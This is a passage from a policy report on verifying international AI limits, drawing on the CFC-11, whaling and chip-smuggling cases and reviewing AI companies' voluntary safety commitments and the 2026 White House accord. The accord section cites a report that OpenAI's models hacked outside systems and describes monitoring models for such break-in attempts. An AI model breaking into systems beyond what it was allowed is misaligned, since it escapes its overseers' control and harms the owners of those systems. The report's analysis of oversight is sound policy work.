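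Montzka and colleagues tested whether something other than new production could explain the increase. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain at most half of it. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Most likely, someone was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

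A second team narrowed down the location in 2019, using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The scientists used weather data to work out where polluted air reaching the stations had come from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* attributes at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

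The measurements could not identify the factories, but journalists and environmental investigators had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. CSIRO's *Global CFC emissions now declining again as expected under the Montreal Protocol* records that China quickly announced new inspections and stronger enforcement. Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. When two teams published these results in February 2021, Stephen Montzka said the treaty "appears to have passed" a major test, according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado.

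The timing leaves some doubt about how much of the fall in emissions was due to exposure. In eastern China, emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 dropped a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Production may therefore have begun to decline in 2017, before the discovery became public. Enforcement probably still helped bring emissions down so far and so fast.

### What the air samples did not fix

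Up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 may remain in foam and equipment in eastern China, and much of it will eventually leak. Measurements of other gases show mixed results. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a successful phase-out. But *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, which draws on about 12,000 air samples, reports that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical. The ban on using it as a solvent and cleaning agent had taken full effect in 2010.

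Some of the remaining damage is legal because the protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators had assumed only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. The new projection is 3.6%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Solving this problem, which air samples revealed, requires a change in the rules.

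### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

A sceptic could say that the Montreal Protocol worked because countries had to give up little. Once substitutes were available, phasing out CFCs was a much smaller sacrifice for most countries than giving up frontier AI would be. CFC-11 also spreads through the whole atmosphere, so nobody can keep it hidden on a closed site. And the Chinese government had much less at stake in a few foam makers' profits than a state would have in a secret AI programme.

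Whaling was in some ways easier to regulate than CFCs, but its regulation still failed. In 1961–62, only 21 factory fleets hunted in the Antarctic, under five main whaling countries, while thousands of firms around the world used CFCs. Factory ships were huge and had to return to port. Vegetable oils could replace most whale oil, though this mattered little to Soviet crews working to production targets. Having a few large, visible fleets was not enough when the International Whaling Commission (IWC) relied on whalers to report their own catches.

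The government's role is a more serious obstacle to applying the ozone lesson to AI. In the Soviet Union, the ministry responsible for enforcing the whaling rules organised the violations. In China, the evidence pointed to private firms, which the government could act against without giving up anything it valued highly. If the CFC-11 had come from a secret state programme, the same air samples would have exposed it but could not have made the government stop. The CFC-11 case is good evidence that independent measurement can detect cheating, but weaker evidence that detection will end it.

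### What could serve as an air sample for AI?

Much of what outsiders know about frontier training comes from AI companies' own reports, just as whaling catch statistics came from the fleets themselves. An independent check would have to use something developers cannot avoid producing, such as heat. A site with 100,000 advanced chips, each drawing roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, would use about 140 megawatts and release almost all of it as heat. Satellites may be able to detect the heat or the cooling equipment, and grid operators would know about the demand if the site used public power.

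But a data centre gives off the same heat whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The CFC-11 measurements were stronger evidence of a violation because almost all new production of the gas was illegal, so any unexplained increase was suspicious.

Counting chips would come closer to the scientists' method. Auditors could count the advanced chips that factories have made, subtract those at declared sites or known to be scrapped, and investigate the rest. Suppose the world has 20 million advanced chips and the auditors can account for 95% of them. The missing million could be bookkeeping errors, or they could be supplying ten secret sites with 100,000 chips each. The CFC-11 violation stood out because it raised global emissions by about a quarter, whereas one such site would hold only 0.5% of the world's chips.

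Finished models are another source of evidence. Geneticists have found meat from illegally caught whales by testing meat sold in Japanese and Korean markets. Outside testers could similarly check whether a released model's abilities fit the computing power its developer declared. They would miss any model kept secret, and an unexpectedly capable model could be the result of better algorithms rather than undeclared computing power.

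These limits affect what a rule should forbid. A ban on certain kinds of training would be hard to check from outside, but inspectors could detect a violation of a ban on large undeclared data centres by finding the building. The tanker rules similarly let port officials look for a tank instead of a discharge in mid-ocean. Inspectors would still need to find out what the declared sites were doing. They would also have to work much faster than the ozone scientists, who published their finding about five years after the emissions began to rise, because a delay that the ozone layer could withstand would probably make a limit on AI models ineffective.

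## US controls on AI chip exports and the smuggling around them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers without one. Several hundred thousand of the world's advanced AI chips are now unaccounted for. The smuggling is the best-measured case of people evading a rule about AI, because researchers can estimate how many chips were smuggled from indictments and from reporters' interviews with dealers.

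### What the rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls and tightened them in October 2023. The controls restrict chips by performance, so Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, made a weaker model for China, the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of the smuggling, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for them too. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

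In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such exports, but now judges each application separately. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. BIS still presumes it will refuse exports of stronger chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

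From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had shipped, although BIS had approved licences worth about $10 billion. Chinese reluctance may be one reason. White House adviser David Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

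For a long time, Chinese companies could generally avoid the controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on.

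### Front companies and willing sellers

Smugglers usually buy the chips legally and lie about the destination. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) describes two main routes. In the first, shell companies outside China buy fairly small batches from resellers and ship them on, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. In the second, a real cloud-computing company in a third country buys large quantities from server makers and sends some of them to China.

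In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four men with using a sham property business in Tampa, Florida, to send chips to China through Malaysia, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). That case involved hundreds of chips, but other dealers handled thousands, and one broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. Researchers at CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers had little reason to hide, because Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

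Sellers outside China have weak incentives to check their customers. A sale to a front company earns as much as a sale to an honest buyer, and a seller who asks questions may lose the order. CNAS adds that chip companies lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia's own licence requests relied on possible smuggling fronts to help with sales to China. But after prosecutors charged three people over a planned shipment through Thailand, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its screening and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

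### The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer, known as Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and falsely claimed to be the final user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

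According to the Justice Department, the alleged conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to get through inspections. The dummies were non-working copies of machines that had already left for China. Supermicro's compliance team audited the stock in August 2025. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies.

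US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, in 2024, after their own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Reporters later found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own checks had located only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained.

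On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases in a new indictment. It added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant and alleged that the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are at large. Agents arrested Sun in March, but the December announcement did not name him. The court has not tried any of these allegations. Supermicro said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating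 the company and six other people.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the combined computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

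Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first, diversion, starts with reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Some of these claims may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The model therefore allows for reporting errors, and it counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips.

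The remaining cases are only those that somebody noticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all diversion, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but that the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. (A footnote gives the upper limit as 60%.) This assumption causes much of the uncertainty. For example, if about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

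The second estimate, based on resale inside China, gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplies a range of dealer numbers by a range of yearly sales per dealer, then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. For example, 75 dealers selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000 a year, and if they handled 82% of the trade, the total would be about 183,000. Nobody knows how many chips a typical dealer sells, so the model allows from about 200 to 12,000 a year.

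The two estimates agree fairly well, but this only modestly supports the combined figure, because both have very wide ranges and draw on some of the same reports. Epoch AI also treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies with separate chips. The December indictment does not show that the two sets of chips overlap, but it makes some double counting more plausible. If they overlapped completely, the alleged total would fall from about 282,000 chips to about 171,000.

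Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended that work to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
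| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in the type of chip than in the number, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were powerful recent models. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions about dealers could affect all three estimates.

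### Who enforces the rules

BIS polices exports of many goods besides AI chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million for the year and 25 officials stationed abroad. He called the unit's staff overburdened and asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad. In fiscal 2024, BIS officers carried out just over 1,400 checks on buyers in 60 countries, according to findings in a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). The alleged dummy servers suggest that more visits may not be enough if inspectors only count servers.

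BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, though the largest recent settlement that Kessler cited, for $252 million, concerned chip-making equipment. Whether such penalties deter smugglers depends on how much the smugglers profit. Epoch AI's case list includes a dealer who reportedly charged $103 million for servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price. If such a deal had a 25% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $212 million for the expected loss to be greater than the $53 million markup. This calculation ignores the dealer's costs and the threat of prison. Some sellers also live where American courts cannot reach them.

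The government has also sent mixed signals about how strictly to apply the controls. Kessler told Congress that licensing had been too lax before Trump returned to office, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. At the July hearing, members of both parties complained that BIS had added no companies to its main trade blacklist in eight months. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten chip licensing, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

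CNAS proposes that chips should help to report their own location. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A dummy server could not reply correctly. If the owner of a chip in Malaysia had to pass this test every month, BIS would learn within weeks if the chip disappeared, and would know who had bought it. But the test would not show where a missing chip had gone, and a chip might fail to reply because it was broken or disconnected. The test would also do nothing about chips already in China. CNAS also recommends that exporters tell BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands, and that Congress pay whistleblowers a share of the fines.

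### Leaky but perhaps effective

CNAS concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Epoch AI's later median estimate strengthens that case, because it found that smuggled chips added about half to the computing power China had bought legally or made itself. These chips included some of the best available, among them Blackwells that the United States had never approved for sale to China.

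Supporters of the controls can use the same figures. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, then China held only about 9% of the world's stock, including smuggled chips. Some Chinese buyers also paid about twice the manufacturer's price. But the higher costs did not always reach users. CNAS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

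The effect of the controls depends on how much computing power China would have had without them, which nobody knows. If it would have held 20% of the world's stock, the controls cut its share by more than half despite the smuggling, but if it would have held 10%, they achieved very little. The first figure seems closer to the truth, because Chinese developers strongly preferred Nvidia's chips. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, and only two had used Chinese chips. The controls therefore seem to work like the speed limits discussed earlier, which slow traffic even though many drivers break them. This argument is weaker for 2026, when China's own reluctance to import the H20 and H200 also held down its supply.

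Chip smuggling into China is a poor guide to how a treaty partner would behave. The United States imposed its controls on a rival that never accepted them, so China had no duty to help American investigators. A government that had signed a treaty limiting AI could outlaw the trade, declare its chips and let inspectors count them. It could also use its own officials to hide chips, as the Soviet fisheries ministry hid whale catches, with far more resources than a private smuggler has. Either way, inspectors would start with hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody can locate, enough to equip several large secret data centres.

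## Safety promises made by AI companies

Unlike China, which never accepted the American chip controls, AI companies have agreed to several sets of safety rules since 2023. Some are promises to governments, and others are policies the companies wrote themselves. These commitments carry no penalties and do not bind any state. But they cover many of the companies that an international agreement would have to restrain, and they show which restraints those companies will accept while competing.

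### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They would protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

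The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no way of checking them, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the promises into 30 parts, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point for a part if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had carried that part out.

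The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows how many companies earned the point for some of the parts.

| Part of the promises | Companies earning the point (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
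| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the agreed list | 2 |
| Give safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company published its models' abilities, which is unsurprising because doing so also advertises the models. Far fewer showed that they had let the government see private information or given safety staff real power. Of the eight promises, the companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but companies that made no such models passed automatically. The eight companies that made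 them averaged about 84%.

A company could score zero without having broken a promise. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, and they may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Other scores were generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The promises were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements.

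The scores measure how well companies complied with the promises, not how effective the promises were. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the promises than the second group's. If so, much of the first group's compliance would have happened without the promises.

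### Promises to stop

The White House promises did not name a point at which a company should stop. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further by making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the limits it had set.

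Each company set its own limits and judged whether it had reached them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Even if all 12 signed in Seoul, at least four of the original signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline.

Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set conditional rules. For example, if a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if they were not ready. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these filters in May 2025. This is some evidence that the policy worked,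 although it comes from the company itself.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. These included security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when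 Anthropic gave up the promise.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Some of the planned safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

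The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models were not dangerous enough to cross a threshold, since crossing one could force an expensive pause. Iraq and the Soviet whaling fleet had similar reasons to misreport, but they had to deceive an outside body, while Anthropic judged its own models.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports require outside review only in limited circumstances. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same.

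The original promise was weaker than many people thought. A clause in the 2023 version let Anthropic relax its rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an open retreat to a promise the company would not have kept. But they fear other companies will copy the retreat without adding the new reports. They also think a report admitting unacceptable risk would alarm governments much less than a pause would.

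On 18 November 2026, a harsher statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision as evidence, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers, and people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

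Anthropic and its critics disagree about what a careful company achieves by staying at the front. Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would move at the same speed whatever it did. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none slows down. Some rivals may be hurrying partly because Anthropic is close behind or ahead of them. If so, a pause by Anthropic might have slowed them a little, though it is hard to believe it would have stopped them.

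### When a rival is close

Whether a company can keep such a promise without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose new safeguards take four months to build. A company that is six months ahead can pause for all four and still lead by two. If it is only one month ahead, it ends up three months behind. Companies are also most tempted to release models without adequate safeguards when the race is close, so the public most needs the promise when keeping it is most likely to put a company behind.

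One solution is to make the promise depend on what others do, as in the stag hunt. Anthropic's policy now includes commitments to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Under its new policy, it begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both adopt the second approach, each can wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen its commitments first. They would also need a way to verify each other's safeguards, which no company's policy can provide alone. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers.

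### The accord of September 2026

By then the US government had begun testing some models before their release, also by voluntary agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such tests in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in June led to a broader voluntary framework for reviewing models, but the administration kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked in September for the framework to be published. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to do, so they cannot score the companies as Wang and colleagues did on the 2023 promises.

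On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 promises, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent board members should oversee both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

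The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to the timetable below. It comes from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
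| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim only) |

These promises are more specific than most of those made in 2023, and an outsider can at least see whether a company has announced a plan. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also choose and pay them, as the Soviet fisheries ministry employed its own whaling inspectors. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for those auditors and can punish those who ignore them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

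An internal safety team is useful only if managers listen to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's outside auditor and board committee could help, because they give a worried employee someone else to tell. They would be less help to a foreign government deciding whether to restrain its own companies, because the auditor reports to the American company's board.

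### Companies ask for binding rules

Some people in the industry want more than promises. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. After signing the accord later that month, Amodei called it only "a start".

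In November Amodei proposed legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government block dangerous training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

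David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The worry has a basis, because compliance costs rise more slowly than revenue as a company grows. In an invented example, assessments and evaluators costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 50% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. A rule could avoid this by exempting small developers, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens.

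The waiting period is harder to classify. Suppose one company is 60 days ahead of another and both must wait 75 days before using their new models for research. The first is still 60 days ahead afterwards. The rule keeps the leading companies in the same order, which may make it easier for them to accept and lends some support to Sacks's charge. Among the companies it covers, it also removes the difficulty that Anthropic cited in February, since none falls behind the others by obeying. But a Chinese developer outside an American law would gain the full 75 days. Anthropic might profit from its proposals, which is a reason to examine their details but does not show that they are wrong.

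### A route to law, or a substitute for it

Voluntary promises have already influenced some laws. Anthropic notes that company frameworks helped to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Developers of frontier models now have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which several companies were already doing voluntarily. Their working examples made it easier for legislators to require the same of everyone. But the two American state laws let companies set their own risk thresholds, so they mainly impose a duty to publish and do not require companies to pause.

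Self-regulation also lets companies try different methods and revise them quickly, which is useful when the tests themselves are unreliable. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards an industry standard. However, this flexibility also lets a company rewrite a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

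At the federal level, promises have so far taken the place of law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes new safety legislation. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but sets no condition or date. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks. Congress might have remained deadlocked without any promises, but the administration can cite them when others call for legislation.

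Legislators in California, New York and the EU acted because they wanted rules, and they had the companies' frameworks to work from. A future Congress could use the accord the same way if the minimum standards due in January are public and precise. Wang and colleagues recommend that a promise specify its goal, the companies it applies to and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Legislators would need to settle the same points before writing a law, as would diplomats negotiating a treaty.

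## AI summits, treaties and US–China talks

Governments have also made many promises about AI since 2023, and most of them are easy to keep. The table lists the main international texts and the European Union's AI Act, which is law in 27 countries. If a text's legal force is listed as "none", a state can ignore it without breaking any law.

| Text | Date | Parties | Legal force | What it asks for | Who checks |
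|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | Joint work on the risks of frontier AI | Nobody |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China did not sign | None | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Nobody |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | About 60, including China; the US and Britain refused | None | Open, inclusive and safe AI | Nobody |
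| New Delhi declaration | Feb 2026 | More than 80, including the US and China | None | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened Sept 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the US; not China | Binds states that ratify it | AI that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National bodies; a conference of members |
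| EU AI Act | In force Aug 2024 | 27 EU members | Binding, with fines | Bans some uses; sets duties for risky systems and large models | The EU's AI Office; national authorities |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Aug 2025 | All UN members | None | A yearly scientific report and meeting | Nobody |
| US-led declaration on military AI | Feb 2023 | More than 50; not China | None | Testing and human responsibility | Nobody |
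| Seoul blueprint on military AI | Sept 2024 | About 60; not China | None | Human control of nuclear weapons use, among other principles | Nobody |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | Feb 2026 | 35; not the US or China | None | Human responsibility, testing and training | Nobody |
| US–China statement in Lima | Nov 2024 | The US and China | None | Human control of nuclear weapons use | Nobody |
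| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Sept 2026 | The US and China | None | Talks, and warnings of serious incidents | Nobody |

Governments have signed most readily when a text asked for little. At the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park, they recognised that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and agreed to study it together. Six months later in Seoul, ministers agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe. China took part in Seoul but did not sign. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit. The United States warned against excessive regulation, while Britain said the text was too vague on global governance and national security. Both signed the later New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

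Support for declarations on military AI has shrunk. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the 100 countries at a 2024 conference in Seoul adopted its blueprint. At the next conference, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the declaration, and the United States joined China in declining to endorse it.

### Binding rules and what they leave out

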